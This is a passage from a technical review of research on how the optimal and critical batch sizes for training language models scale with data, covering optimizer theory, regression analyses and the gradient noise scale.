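The effect could lower or raise the fitted exponent. If training needs a memory of the same number of tokens regardless of dataset size, the penalty for a short memory would start at the same batch size everywhere and make the fitted exponent too low, as a sweep that starts too high does. But Zhang and colleagues found that longer runs need a higher β2. If the necessary memory grows with the dataset, so does the smallest batch that provides it at a fixed β2, and the fitted exponent partly measures how quickly the memory Adam needs grows.

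Incomplete tuning can also put large batches at a disadvantage. In Marek and colleagues' tests, a batch of one sequence came close to its best loss across all the learning rates and values of β1 and β2 they tried, while the loss of larger batches rose sharply when any of these was poorly set. A coarse grid of learning rates therefore biases the comparison against large batches, while fixing β2 biases it against small ones.

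If better tuning removes the penalty for small batches, the lowest-loss batch size is no longer well defined, because a wide range of sizes does equally well. The upper end of that range is essentially the critical batch size. Zhang and colleagues found that it grows with data even when β2 is tuned, so its growth does not depend on the small-batch penalty. The lower end matters little for the largest runs. Marek and colleagues recommend the smallest batch that keeps the processors fully busy, which can be many millions of tokens on a large cluster.

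### Normalized updates and a true optimum

The other explanation is that Adam's rescaling itself creates an optimal batch size. Shulgin and colleagues study a family of optimizers that move the weights a fixed distance η per step, in a direction that depends on a running average of the gradient but not on the average's length. The family includes sign descent with momentum, a common stand-in for Adam that moves each weight up or down by η according to the sign of that weight's average gradient. Muon also belongs to this family.

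Each step of the running average keeps a fraction 1 − α of the old value and adds α times the new gradient, so the average covers roughly the last 1/α batches. A momentum of 0.9 means α = 0.1. Shulgin and colleagues take a bound that Kovalev proved in 2025 for the smallest expected gradient length during a run of S steps:

Δ/(η·S) + 2ρσ/(α·√B·S) + 2ρσ·√(α/B) + 7Lη/2 + 2Lη/α

Δ, L and σ have the same meaning as before, and ρ is a constant that converts between two ways of measuring a gradient's length. Each term describes a different source of error:

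- Δ/(η·S) is the error from not traveling far enough. S steps of length η cover a distance of at most η·S.
- 2ρσ/(α·√B·S) comes from the start of the run. The running average begins with one noisy batch gradient, takes about 1/α steps to forget it, and the resulting error is spread over S steps.
- 2ρσ·√(α/B) is the noise that remains in the running average. It covers about B/α examples, so its error is proportional to 1/√(B/α).
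- 7Lη/2 arises because the gradient changes during a step.
- 2Lη/α is the cost of old information. Some gradients in the average are 1/α steps old, and the weights have since moved by up to η/α.

The third term does not contain η, so a smaller learning rate can't make up for a small batch here as it can in the SGD bound, where it reduces the noise. This is because the step has the same length however unreliable its direction is. Only a larger batch or a longer average reduces this error.

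Suppose first that momentum stays fixed, as it does in most training. In a long run the start-up term is negligible, and with S = D/B the bound has the form

c1·B/(η·D) + c2/√B + c3·η.

The best learning rate is η = √(c1·B/(c3·D)). Substituting it leaves

2·√(c1·c3·B/D) + c2/√B,

in which the first term rises with the batch size and the second falls. Setting the derivative to zero gives

B* = c2·√D / (2·√(c1·c3)).

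The best batch size therefore grows as D^(1/2), and quadrupling the data doubles it. The minimum is flat here too. A batch half or twice the best size raises this bound by only 6%, and one off by a factor of four raises it by 25%.

### Tuning momentum along with the batch

If α can change as well, the three largest terms of the bound are c1·B/(η·D), c2·√(α/B) and c3·η/α, with slightly different constants. After tuning η, these reduce to

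2·√(c1·c3·B/(α·D)) + c2·√(α/B).

Now only the ratio α/B matters. Every batch size gives the same result if α is proportional to B/√D, so a longer average can replace a larger batch, and batch size cancels out as it does in SGD.

The best batch size then depends on the two smaller terms. With α proportional to B/√D, the best η is proportional to B/D^(3/4). As the batch size grows, the start-up error falls as 1/√(B·D), while the error from a changing gradient rises as B/D^(3/4). The two errors balance when B^(3/2) is proportional to D^(1/4), so the best batch size grows as D^(1/6).

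This exponent has little practical meaning, as Shulgin and colleagues acknowledge, because the terms that determine it shrink much faster than the rest of the bound. Any batch size that grows no faster than D^(1/2) gives the same rate of improvement if the momentum and learning rate change with it, but faster growth slows learning.

Tuning momentum also doesn't help much when the batch can grow freely. According to the bound, it could save a run with a momentum of 0.9 at most about 9% of its data. Momentum matters much more when the batch size is limited, because a fixed α then leaves an error that more data can't remove.

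The calculation comes close to Marek and colleagues' rule for β2. If α is proportional to B/√D, the average covers a number of examples proportional to √D. Its memory in tokens is therefore the same at every batch size, but should be ten times longer for a hundred times as much data. The two explanations are thus largely compatible, because normalized updates create an optimal batch size when the memory is a fixed number of steps, and that optimum nearly vanishes when the memory is a fixed number of tokens.

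The bound agrees only partly with the experiments, however. It has only one running average, that of the gradient, which corresponds to β1 in Adam. Marek and colleagues found that β1 = 0.9 worked well at every batch size and that only β2 needed to change. Shulgin and colleagues point to research in which Adam did nearly as well with β1 and β2 equal, which would make a single average a reasonable simplification. But the bound does not explain why only β2 mattered in Marek and colleagues' experiments.

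### How well the bound matches real training

The closest match comes from Scion, a relative of Muon and an optimizer that the bound covers. Filatov and colleagues found that its best batch size grew as D^0.45 and its best learning rate fell as D^(−0.28), with an uncertainty of 0.07 in each exponent. The bound with fixed momentum gives exponents of 0.5 and −0.25.

For AdamW, the predicted batch exponent fits about as well, but the predicted learning rate does not. The bound implies that the best learning rate should fall as data and batch size grow together, yet Houyi Li and colleagues found that it rises as D^0.307 for a given model size. Shulgin and colleagues show that it could appear to rise if the extra data went mainly into larger batches rather than more steps. With Step Law's batch exponent, however, their formula gives a learning rate exponent of 0.571 − 0.75, or about −0.18, so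 the predicted rate still falls. Since both predictions come from the same calculation, the batch exponent may be right by luck.

Shulgin and colleagues' own experiment tested only the learning rate. They trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on up to 5 billion tokens. At the end of training, the best learning rate was 0.001 for a batch of 32, 0.003 for 128 and 0.01 for 512. The bound predicts that the best learning rate doubles each time the batch quadruples. It roughly tripled, which is compatible with doubling because the learning rates tested were so widely spaced.

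The predicted exponent also depends on how quickly averaging reduces gradient noise. The bound assumes that averaging B examples reduces the error as B^(−1/2). Occasional very large gradients can make the error fall more slowly, as B^(−p) with p below 1/2. Repeating the fixed-momentum calculation with this change gives a batch exponent of 1/(1 + 2p), so p = 0.375 would reproduce Step Law's 0.571. Exponents below 0.5, such as Bergsma and colleagues' 0.383, would require p above 1/2. The noise would then have to average out faster than it does for independent examples, which is hard to justify.

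### A regression problem with an exact answer

Zhang and colleagues took a different approach and solved a simple learning problem exactly, up to constant factors. The model predicts a number y from a long list of inputs x by linear regression. It sees D examples once each and trains by SGD with a constant learning rate, and the result is the average of the weights over all steps. Two exponents, both above 1, describe the problem:

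- a describes the inputs. Sorted from largest to smallest, the variance of x along its i-th direction is i^(−a). A large a means that most of the variation lies in a few directions.
- b describes the target. The i-th direction accounts for a share of the signal proportional to i^(−b), so a large b means that a few directions contain nearly everything worth learning.

As in the general SGD bound, the error depends on the learning rate and batch size only through η/B. Let x = D·η/B, a measure of how far training has gone. When b lies between a and 2a + 1, the error above the unavoidable noise is proportional to

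x^(−(b−1)/a) + x^(1/a)/D.

The first term is the part of the signal that the model has not yet learned, and the second is the noise it has absorbed. They are equal when x = D^(a/b), so the best η/B is D^(a/b − 1). A very small batch with a very small learning rate achieves this ratio, but so does a large batch with the highest stable learning rate, in far fewer steps. Since that learning rate is a constant, the largest batch that keeps the best rate of learning is of order

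B* = D^(1 − a/min(b, 2a+1)).

The minimum appears because the first term stops improving once b exceeds 2a + 1. If b is at most a, the unlearned signal always dominates, the model needs as many steps as possible, and B* = 1. B* is a critical batch size, not an optimal one. Because the calculation ignores constant factors, B* doesn't correspond to either the 20% or the 100% threshold for extra data.

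For example, with a = 2 and b = 3 the exponent is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, so a thousand times as much data allows a batch ten times as large.

Zhang and colleagues' formula allows exponents between 0 and 2/3 when noise is the main source of error, not between 0 and 1/2 as they say in their informal summary of the theorem. The exponent exceeds 1/2 whenever b is greater than 2a. For example, a = 2 and b = 5 give 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. The highest value for a given a is (a + 1)/(2a + 1), which approaches 2/3 as a approaches 1. The range from 0 to 2/3 includes the exponents of the three main laws for the optimal batch size, 0.383 to 0.571, but not the 0.82 that von Rütte and colleagues found for diffusion language models.

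Because this range is so wide and nobody knows a and b for language, the theorem is easy to reconcile with most measurements. But how fast the loss falls with data constrains the batch exponent. At the best setting, the error in the regression problem falls as D^(−(1 − 1/b)). Since a is above 1, the batch exponent 1 − a/b is smaller than 1 − 1/b. Estimates from the Chinchilla models put the corresponding exponent for language-model loss at 0.28 to 0.37. If the analogy held, the critical batch size should grow more slowly than D^0.37, but Zhang and colleagues measured D^0.47 at 20% extra data.

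One likely reason for the mismatch is the optimizer. The theorem is about SGD without momentum, which did much worse than Adam in the same study's language-model experiments.

### Momentum in the regression problem

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum in large-batch training*, tried each of two classic forms of momentum on nearly the same regression problem. Polyak momentum adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new step. Nesterov momentum does this too, but computes the gradient at the point where momentum alone would move the weights.

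Their results depend mainly on s, which equals (b − 1)/a in the notation above and is larger for easier problems. With SGD, the error after S steps is proportional to

(η·S)^(−s) + σ²·η/B.

Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they evaluate the final weights, which contain more noise than an average over the run.

The two terms are equal when η/B is D^(−s/(s+1)), which is therefore the best ratio. Since η cannot exceed a constant, the critical batch size for SGD grows as D^(s/(s+1)).

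Polyak momentum raises this limit. Successive steps reinforce each other, so the effective learning rate is η/(1 − β), and increasing β can keep it proportional to a growing batch size. But stronger momentum also makes the effects of the starting point last longer, about 1/(1 − β) steps, and a run has only D/B steps. Combining the two conditions gives a critical batch size that grows as D^((2s+1)/(2s+2)). The lowest achievable error is the same as for SGD, but momentum can reach it at much larger batches.

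Nesterov momentum does more, because looking ahead damps the noise along the steepest directions. Above the critical batch size of SGD, the error falls faster with data than at small batches. The fastest decline occurs when the batch grows as

D^((2s + 1/a)/(2s + 1 + 1/a)).

This is a true optimum, and it arises even without normalized updates. With a = 2 and s = 1/2, the best batch size grows as D^0.6 and the error falls as D^(−0.4), compared with D^(−1/3) for small batches.

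Simulations of the regression problem with 16,384 examples reproduced these patterns. An image classifier trained on ImageNet roughly reproduced them too, with Polyak momentum matching SGD's best result over a wider range of batch sizes and Nesterov momentum beating both at large batches. Wang and colleagues list language models as an open question.

### One-third is an exponent of the loss

*Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* studies a single layer, similar to the output layer of a language model, trained to reproduce the choices of a fixed "teacher" layer. With the learning rate and batch size tuned for each amount of data, the loss fell as about D^(−1/3) for SGD, Adam, Muon and four related optimizers. The one-third in the title refers to this fall in loss, not to a batch size that grows as D^(1/3).

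In the accompanying analysis, the learning rate and batch size affect the loss only through the ratio η/B for SGD and approximately η/√B for Adam. Every batch size therefore gives the same loss once the learning rate is tuned, which counts against the idea that Adam's rescaling must produce an optimal batch size.

The exception was sign descent, whose loss fell more slowly than D^(−1/3) at a fixed batch size, especially a small one. It reached that rate only when the batch size could change with D. Shulgin and colleagues' bound predicts this behavior for normalized updates. The result suggests that sign descent is a poor substitute for Adam in studying batch size.

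### Predicted and fitted exponents

The table compares the theories. The regression results depend on the problem's difficulty, so the last four rows assume that the tuned loss falls as D^(−1/3), an exponent within the range measured for language models.

| Optimizer in the theory | Batch size it describes | Exponent of D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normalized updates, fixed momentum | optimal | 0.50 |
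| Normalized updates, tuned momentum | optimal, but many others are nearly as good | 0.17 |
| SGD, weights averaged over the run | critical | below 0.33 |
| SGD, final weights | critical | 0.33 |
| Polyak momentum, final weights | critical | 0.67 |
| Nesterov momentum, final weights | optimal | 0.33 to 0.67 |

The main fitted exponents for the optimal batch size are 0.383, 0.460 and 0.571. The sweeps kept momentum fixed, so the most relevant prediction is the 0.50 for fixed momentum, which falls in the middle of these values. For the critical batch size, the fitted exponents are 0.47 at 20% extra data and 0.462 at 100%, although Zhang and colleagues' curves imply about 0.62 at 100%. The exponents for the critical batch size lie between the predictions for SGD and for Polyak momentum.

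This moderately supports an exponent near 0.5, but the theories disagree with each other more than the measurements do. If the best batch size is 1 million tokens at 100 billion tokens of data, then at 10 trillion tokens of data an exponent of 0.17 gives 2.2 million, 0.50 gives 10 million and 0.67 gives 22 million. The three main fitted laws give 6 to 15 million.

Several assumptions behind the predictions are false for real language models. All of these derivations use a constant learning rate, while most large runs lower it at the end, which removes much of the noise that hurts small batches. They also leave out weight decay, which Bergsma and colleagues had to retune for each batch size. The regression problems are linear with fixed features, whereas a neural network learns new features as it trains. Shulgin and colleagues minimize a worst-case upper bound on the length of the gradient,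 and the batch size that does this may not minimize the loss, particularly because the loss changes so little with batch size near the optimum.

Repeating Step Law's experiments on several dataset sizes, with β2 retuned for every batch size, could separate the explanations. If the smallest batch size were then best for every dataset size, the published laws would mostly result from keeping β2 fixed. If the best batch size were larger than that and still grew with the dataset, the cause would have to be the optimizer's updates themselves or some setting that nobody has yet tuned.

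## The gradient noise scale as a test of small and large batches

A single training run is enough to measure the gradient noise scale, which compares the noise in the gradient with the gradient itself. Finding the best batch size for several dataset sizes takes hundreds of runs. Gray, Tiwari and colleagues note in *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024) that OpenAI used the noise scale to guide the batch size of GPT-3. Bingrui Li and colleagues use a version of it to argue that the earlier batch-size laws are based only on small batches. Their argument depends on how well the noise scale predicts the critical batch size.

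### The loss after one noisy step

Let w be the model's weights, L(w) the loss, G the true gradient, and g the average gradient over a random batch of B sequences. A step of plain SGD with learning rate ε moves the weights to w − ε·g. If the step is short, a second-order expansion gives the new loss:

L(w − ε·g) ≈ L(w) − ε·Gᵀg + ½·ε²·gᵀHg.

Gᵀg is the sum of the products of matching coordinates of G and g. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the loss curves in each direction. The middle term is the progress the step would make if the slope stayed the same, and the last term is the progress lost to curvature.

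McCandlish and colleagues average this expression over random batches. On average, g equals G. Its covariance matrix is Σ/B, where Σ contains the variances and covariances of the gradient for a single sequence. The average loss after the step is therefore

L(w) − ε·|G|² + ½·ε²·(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B).

Here |G|² is the squared length of G, and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Noise adds to the curvature penalty, by an amount that shrinks as the batch grows, but doesn't change the progress term.

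Setting the derivative with respect to ε to zero gives the best learning rate, |G|²/(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B). At that rate the loss falls by

½·|G|⁴/(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B) = ΔL_max/(1 + B_noise/B).

ΔL_max is the reduction from a noiseless step, ½·|G|⁴/(GᵀHG), and

B_noise = tr(HΣ)/(GᵀHG)

is the full form of the gradient noise scale. A step with B = B_noise achieves half of the possible reduction.

The Hessian of a model with a billion weights has 10^18 entries, so researchers nearly always use a simpler form. If the loss curves equally in every direction, H is a multiple of the identity matrix, and the multiple cancels:

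B_simple = tr(Σ)/|G|².

The simple noise scale, B_simple, is the variance of the single-example gradient, summed over all weights, divided by the squared length of the true gradient G. For a batch of B examples, B_simple/B is the average squared error of the batch gradient, relative to |G|².

For example, suppose |G|² = 1 and tr(Σ) = 1,000, with each sequence counted as one example. The noise scale is then 1,000 sequences.

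- A batch of 512 sequences is small. The squared noise is 1.95 times the squared gradient, and a step achieves 34% of the possible reduction. Doubling the batch raises this to 51%, so each step makes about 1.5 times as much progress.
- A batch of 8,192 sequences is large. The squared noise is only 0.12 times the squared gradient, and a step achieves 89% of the possible reduction. Doubling the batch raises this to 94%, for twice the data.

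### Measuring it from two batch sizes

Nobody can observe G directly, but the squared length of a batch gradient is on average |G|² + tr(Σ)/B, so its average at two batch sizes gives two equations for the two unknowns. With batches of b and B sequences, where b is the smaller, the solutions are

|G|² = (B·|g_B|² − b·|g_b|²)/(B − b)

tr(Σ) = (|g_b|² − |g_B|²)/(1/b − 1/B).

In the example above, the average squared length would be 16.625 for batches of 64 sequences and 2.953 for batches of 512. The first formula gives (1,512 − 1,064)/448 = 1, and the second gives 13.672/0.013672 = 1,000.

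Large training runs already produce both numbers used in the formulas. For example, if eight processors each compute a gradient over 64 sequences and then average the results, the two numbers are the squared lengths of the gradients before and after averaging.

A single measurement is very noisy because the formula for |G|² subtracts two large numbers. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, even found some negative estimates of this squared length. The usual remedy is to average the noise scale's numerator and denominator separately over many steps before dividing.

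Gray and colleagues simulated the measurement and found that, for the same amount of data, the smaller of the two batches should be as small as possible, while the size of the larger one doesn't matter. They therefore compute the length of each sequence's gradient separately. In a language model with 111 million parameters, they found that the normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network and contain few weights, had almost the same noise scale as the whole model. Tracking only those layers did not slow training.

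### The version for AdamW

Because AdamW divides each coordinate of its step by √v, where v is the running average of the squared gradient, Bingrui Li and colleagues rescale the gradient in the same way before computing the noise scale. If P is the diagonal matrix with the values of v on its diagonal, the preconditioned noise scale is

B_precond = tr(P⁻¹Σ)/|P^(−1/2)·G|².

The numerator sums the weights' gradient variances and the denominator sums their squared true gradients, with each term divided by that weight's v. Weights with small gradients therefore count for much more than in the simple form.

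A model with only two weights shows how much this can matter. Suppose the first weight has a true gradient of 1 and a variance of 100, and the second has a true gradient of 0.01 and a variance of 1. Their individual noise scales are 100 and 10,000 sequences. The model's simple noise scale is 101, because the first weight dominates both sums.

The preconditioned noise scale depends on the batch size of the run because v does. The square of a batch gradient is on average the squared true gradient plus the variance divided by B. If v equals this average, the same weights and text give a preconditioned noise scale of about 645 sequences in a run with batches of 512, and about 3,200 in a run with batches of 8,192. Larger batches remove more noise from v, which gives the noisier weight more influence.

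### The criterion and its gaps

Bingrui Li and colleagues call a batch small if its size is below the preconditioned noise scale throughout training, and large if its size is above the noise scale throughout. In their runs of a 164-million-parameter model with sequences of 1,024 tokens, a batch of 512 sequences was small and a batch of 8,192 was large.

The gradient noise scale usually grows during training, so the test can't classify many intermediate batch sizes as small or large. If the noise scale rises from 500 to 4,000 sequences, for example, a batch of 2,048 sequences starts above it and ends below it.

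A second gap is that Bingrui Li and colleagues describe a batch of 2,048 sequences, about two million tokens, as small without plotting a noise scale from a run with that batch size. The noise scales they plot come from runs with 512 sequences, runs with 8,192, and runs that switch from one to the other. In the two-weight example, a batch of 2,048 would be large by the first run's noise scale of 645 but small by the second run's 3,200. Real models have millions of weights and may behave less erratically, but measuring the noise scale in a run with 2,048 sequences would be a better test.

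The learning rate also affects the measurement. McCandlish and colleagues describe training as having a temperature, which for SGD with small batches is roughly the learning rate divided by the batch size. At a high temperature, the weights bounce around higher up the walls of a valley in the loss, where the slope is steeper. The true gradient is therefore larger relative to the noise, and the noise scale is lower. They tested this by cutting the temperature to a sixteenth for a short part of training, by changing the learning rate, the batch size or both. The noise scale rose about 16-fold in an image classifier and in a small language model, then returned roughly to its earlier value.

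When Gray and colleagues repeated this test on their 111-million-parameter model, changing the learning rate had the predicted effect but changing the batch size did not. The temperature theory therefore holds only partly for modern language models.

A badly chosen learning rate can still distort the noise scale. When Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGNS*, changed the learning rate of one language model by factors of 8 and 16, the noise scale varied by nearly a factor of ten. But when they used the best learning rate for each batch size, runs with batches from 131,000 to 2.1 million tokens had similar noise scales throughout training. The noise scale is therefore much more useful when measured in a run with a well-tuned learning rate.

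The effect also means that lowering the learning rate at the end of training should raise the noise scale. McCandlish and colleagues saw this in image classifiers trained on ImageNet. The noise scale was between 2,000 and 100,000 images in the main phase and reached hundreds of thousands or millions after the learning rate dropped. The same batch size can therefore be larger than the noise scale for most of a run and smaller than it at the end.

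### The 2018 comparison with the critical batch size

The noise scale is useful only if it predicts the critical batch size measured from full training runs. To test this, McCandlish and colleagues trained with many batch sizes, tuned a constant learning rate for each, and fitted the trade-off curve. They defined the critical batch size as the one at which training needs 100% more data than the minimum. They measured the noise scale from a single well-tuned run of each task.

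| Task | Critical batch size | Simple noise scale | Noise scale divided by critical size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifying handwritten digits (MNIST) | 200 images | 900 | 4.5 |
| Classifying house numbers (SVHN) | 500 images | 4,000 | 8 |
| Classifying photographs (ImageNet) | 15,000 images | 30,000 | 2 |
| Compressing house-number images (autoencoder) | 40 images | 2 | 0.05 |
| Predicting text (Billion Word) | 100,000 tokens | 150,000 | 1.5 |
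| Playing Dota 2, one against one | 3 million observations | 300,000 | 0.1 |

McCandlish and colleagues describe this as agreement to within an order of magnitude, which slightly overstates it, since the autoencoder is off by a factor of 20. The errors go in both directions, so no single correction factor would fix them. But the critical batch sizes vary by a factor of 75,000, and the noise scale explains most of that variation. It is good for distinguishing a task that can use a few hundred examples per batch from one that can use a million, but distinguishing 512 sequences from 8,192 is harder because they differ by only a factor of 16.

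The text result showed some of the closest agreement, but it came from an LSTM trained on sequences of only 20 tokens. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. Current language models are transformers, which read thousands of tokens at once, so the agreement may not carry over to them.

### Branching from a checkpoint

Merrill and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI, tested the noise scale on much larger language models. They used OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B, two of the institute's open models, with about 1 and 7 billion parameters. Training each model from scratch at many batch sizes would have cost too much, so they measured the critical batch size at individual points in an existing run:

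1. Take a saved checkpoint from the run.
2. Continue training from it in several separate branches, each with a different batch size. If the batch is k times the original, multiply the learning rate by √k.
3. Stop each branch after 2 billion tokens and smooth its loss.
4. Find the largest batch whose loss is at most 0.01 above that of every smaller batch.

At most of the later checkpoints, they tried batches one to eight times the base size of 1,024 sequences, each 4,096 tokens long. The critical batch size started near zero, grew quickly, and then leveled off at around 4,096 sequences, or 17 million tokens. It followed a similar path in both models, which fits the earlier finding that model size has little effect on it. Merrill and colleagues later used these measurements to decide when to increase the batch size during a run.

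They also measured the simple noise scale at many checkpoints, comparing batches of 1 and 64 sequences and averaging over 4,096 batches each time. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude below the critical batch size. Its curve over time had a similar shape to that of the critical batch size for OLMo 1B, but not for OLMo 7B. They concluded that the noise scale is not a reliable substitute for measuring the critical batch size directly.

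Part of the disagreement may come from their definition of the critical batch size, which limits the rise in loss to 0.01 but does not limit the extra data to 20% or 100%. Aach and colleagues suggest that this is closer to a maximum stable batch size, the largest batch with which training can still recover a given loss, however much extra data that takes.

A rough calculation supports them. By Schaipp's estimate, 5% less data raises the loss by about 0.004 at 100 billion tokens. Each branch trained on 2 billion tokens, or 2% of that, which should lower the loss by only about 0.0015. The tolerance is more than six times as large. A branch could therefore pass the test after learning almost nothing, as long as the larger batch and learning rate did not make the model worse. At a batch size of 4,096 sequences, 2 billion tokens also amount to only about 120 steps.

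Still, the 17 million tokens are not obviously too high. Bergsma and colleagues' law, with its threshold at 100% extra data, gives about 18 million for a run that uses 500 billion tokens at the critical batch size. Merrill and colleagues judged that OLMo 1B reached 4,096 sequences by roughly that point. This estimate extrapolates the law, which describes a batch size for a whole run rather than one moment in it, but the match makes it unlikely that a loose tolerance explains the whole gap.

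It is also unclear how these local measurements relate to the power laws. Merrill and colleagues consider the case where the best fixed batch size is the average of the critical batch size over the run. They show that if the critical size grows as the square root of the data processed so far, the best fixed size grows as the square root of the total data and is two thirds of the critical size at the end of the run. If the critical size grows only logarithmically, so does the best fixed size. They don't claim that their measured curve, which flattens, would reproduce the square-root growth found in other studies.

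### The OpenGNS dataset

OpenGNS, which Aach and colleagues at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre published in November 2026, is the broadest test so far. It contains noise scales and losses from 433 training runs:

- 178 runs of language models with 22 million to 1 billion parameters, on 20 billion tokens of web text, with batches from 33,000 to 2.1 million tokens
- 180 runs of image classifiers with 11 to 179 million parameters
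- 75 runs of diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, with 11 to 169 million parameters.

For each model, Aach and colleagues tried many combinations of batch size and learning rate, and kept only the best learning rate for each batch size. They defined the critical batch size as the batch size at which training needs 20% more data to reach the same loss than it does with the smallest batch in the sweep.

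The noise scale roughly tracked the rise in critical batch size during training for all three kinds of model. It tended to be too low for the language and diffusion models and too high for the classifiers. The direction of these errors was the same at thresholds of 10%, 30% and 50% extra data.

These results are more surprising than they look because the critical batch size was measured at a threshold of 20% extra data. In the original theory, the noise scale predicts the critical batch size at 100% extra data, which is five times the size at 20%. The noise scale should therefore be five times the measured batch size. It was at least too high for the classifiers, which is the expected direction. For the language models, it was below even the 20% batch size, and so less than a fifth of what the theory predicts.

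Aach and colleagues write that the gap for classifiers largely closes under the original definition, which they associate with their threshold of 50% extra data. But the original threshold is the point where training efficiency falls to 50%, which means 100% extra data. By their formula, 50% extra data is an efficiency of 67%. At the original threshold, the noise scale might well be too low for classifiers too.

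The language models' final noise scales were about 0.5 to 1 million tokens. For 20 billion tokens of data, Bergsma and colleagues' law gives a critical batch size of 4 to 5.5 million tokens, depending on whether the 20 billion is the minimum or the amount used at the critical size. This independent comparison suggests that the noise scale underestimates the critical batch size by a factor of 4 to 11, which is large but far less than the several orders of magnitude that Merrill and colleagues reported.

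The sweeps may exaggerate the shortfall somewhat. Aach and colleagues kept Adam's β2 at 0.95 for every language model, which puts small batches at a disadvantage. They used the smallest batch as the reference, so if it used data inefficiently, larger batches look more efficient than they are and the critical size comes out too high. For the two largest language models, the sweeps also started at 262,000 tokens, eight times the smallest batch for the others. Most runs used a single random seed, but a second seed for the classifiers gave almost identical noise scales and somewhat different critical sizes.

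### Unequal curvature

The simple form assumes that the loss curves equally in every direction, which is plainly false for neural networks. To see how much this assumption matters in the worked example, suppose the loss curves 100 times as strongly in one direction as in another, and split the same totals, |G|² = 1 and tr(Σ) = 1,000, between the two directions.

| Share of \|G\|², flat and steep | Share of tr(Σ), flat and steep | Simple noise scale | Full noise scale |
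| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 100 and 900 | 1,000 | 8,266 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 900 and 100 | 1,000 | 121 |

The simple noise scale is the same in both cases, but a batch of 8,192 sequences is just small instead of large in the first, and a batch of 512 is large instead of small in the second.

McCandlish and colleagues acknowledged this problem in 2018. They estimated the full noise scale for one image classifier trained with SGD by searching for the best step length at several batch sizes. The full noise scale predicted the critical batch size better than the simple form did, but in practice the two usually differed by only a small constant factor. Merrill and colleagues reply that even a constant factor is a serious problem if nobody knows its value, because the noise scale is meant to give an actual batch size.

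Language models may be a particularly hard case. A few tokens are extremely common and most are rare, which is known to produce very unequal curvature. Aach and colleagues suggest that this imbalance partly explains their results.

*The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) gives more direct evidence. Raising the batch size 16-fold partway through training a language model left the loss higher than it would otherwise have been. Keeping small-batch updates in only the steepest 0.001% of directions removed up to 59.5% of that gap over the next 8% of training. Keeping them in the same number of random directions barely helped. If so few directions account for most of the harm from a large batch, a single average over all directions can easily miss it.

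The derivation also covers only one step and assumes the best possible step length for each batch. But when McCandlish and colleagues trained two quite different models, the average update settled at about twice the length that would reduce the loss most in that step. In the quadratic approximation, a step twice the best length makes no progress. They think the weights were oscillating across the steepest directions while moving slowly along the others. They argue that the theory can still predict the relative speed of different batch sizes, even if its prediction of the progress per step is wrong.

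### Noise scales for other optimizers

The second false assumption is that the optimizer is plain SGD. The simplest response is preconditioning, but there is little evidence that it helps. McCandlish and colleagues tried it in 2018 with mixed results. *COPUS* (2026), which describes a system that adjusts the batch size during language-model training, reports that preconditioning changed the noise scale by a roughly constant factor and did not improve the system's decisions. The system instead multiplied the ordinary noise scale by 2, a value chosen by experiment. The result was closer to the critical batch size but still did not match it.

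Naganuma, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Batch Sizes Using Non-Euclidean Gradient Noise Scales*, derived new noise scales from the way each optimizer moves the weights. For sign descent, which moves every weight by the same distance η, let |G|₁ be the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's coordinates, and |σ|₁ the sum of their standard deviations for a single sequence. For a model with d weights, the expected reduction in loss is at least

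η·(|G|₁ − |σ|₁/√B) − ½·d·η².

With the best η, this guaranteed reduction is a fraction (1 − √(B_sign/B))² of the noiseless one, where

B_sign = |σ|₁²/|G|₁².

For spectral optimizers such as Muon, they replace the sums of absolute values with sums of singular values, which measure how much a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions.

In this theory, too, the critical batch size is a multiple of the noise scale. To guarantee half of the noiseless progress, sign descent needs a batch of 11.7 times B_sign, while for SGD the multiple is 1. The 11.7 comes from a lower bound, and Naganuma and colleagues warn that it is loose. If every weight has the same gradient and the same normally distributed noise, an exact calculation gives a multiple of only about 1.1. In that case, almost all of the large multiple comes from the bound. The 11.7 therefore may not explain why the noise scale is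 too low for language models, even though Adam resembles sign descent.

They tested the new noise scales by using them to set the batch size during training. They trained a model with 160 million parameters on 3.2 billion tokens, using five optimizers and ten random seeds for each. The new noise scales gave a lower average loss than the simple one with all five optimizers, for example 3.303 against 3.313 with AdamW and 3.306 against 3.318 with Muon.

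The results were weaker for a 1-billion-parameter model. With AdamW, the method reached a loss of 2.802, compared with 2.770 for a constant batch of 256 sequences. The method also sets the batch size by dividing the noise scale by an adjustable constant. The experiments therefore suggest that the new noise scales are better at detecting when the batch can grow, but not that they give the right size without tuning. Naganuma and colleagues list unequal curvature and AdamW's running averages as unsolved problems.

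### A threshold for the critical batch size only

If the noise scale is too low for language models, a batch that the criterion counts as small is below the critical size, but one that it counts as large may be below it too. For a run on 100 billion tokens, Bergsma and colleagues' law gives a critical batch size of about 8.4 million tokens. This is almost exactly the size of the largest batch that Bingrui Li and colleagues tested, 8,192 sequences of 1,024 tokens, so that batch may be at the critical size instead of far beyond it. However, the size of the error is uncertain, because Bingrui Li and colleagues used the preconditioned noise scale, while Merrill and colleagues and Aach and colleagues tested the simple form.

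Even a perfect noise scale would not give the optimal batch size, because in the theory behind it a batch of one sequence always makes the best use of data. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues point out in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) that a critical batch size also does not determine which learning rate to use with a larger batch.

A batch smaller than the noise scale can also waste a good deal of data. If the noise scale is 1,000 sequences, the trade-off curve implies that training with batches of 512 sequences takes 51% more data than the minimum. In Bergsma and colleagues' 610-million-parameter example, the batch of 1,008 sequences was four times the optimum but still below the critical size, so a noise scale that matched the critical size exactly would have classed it as small.

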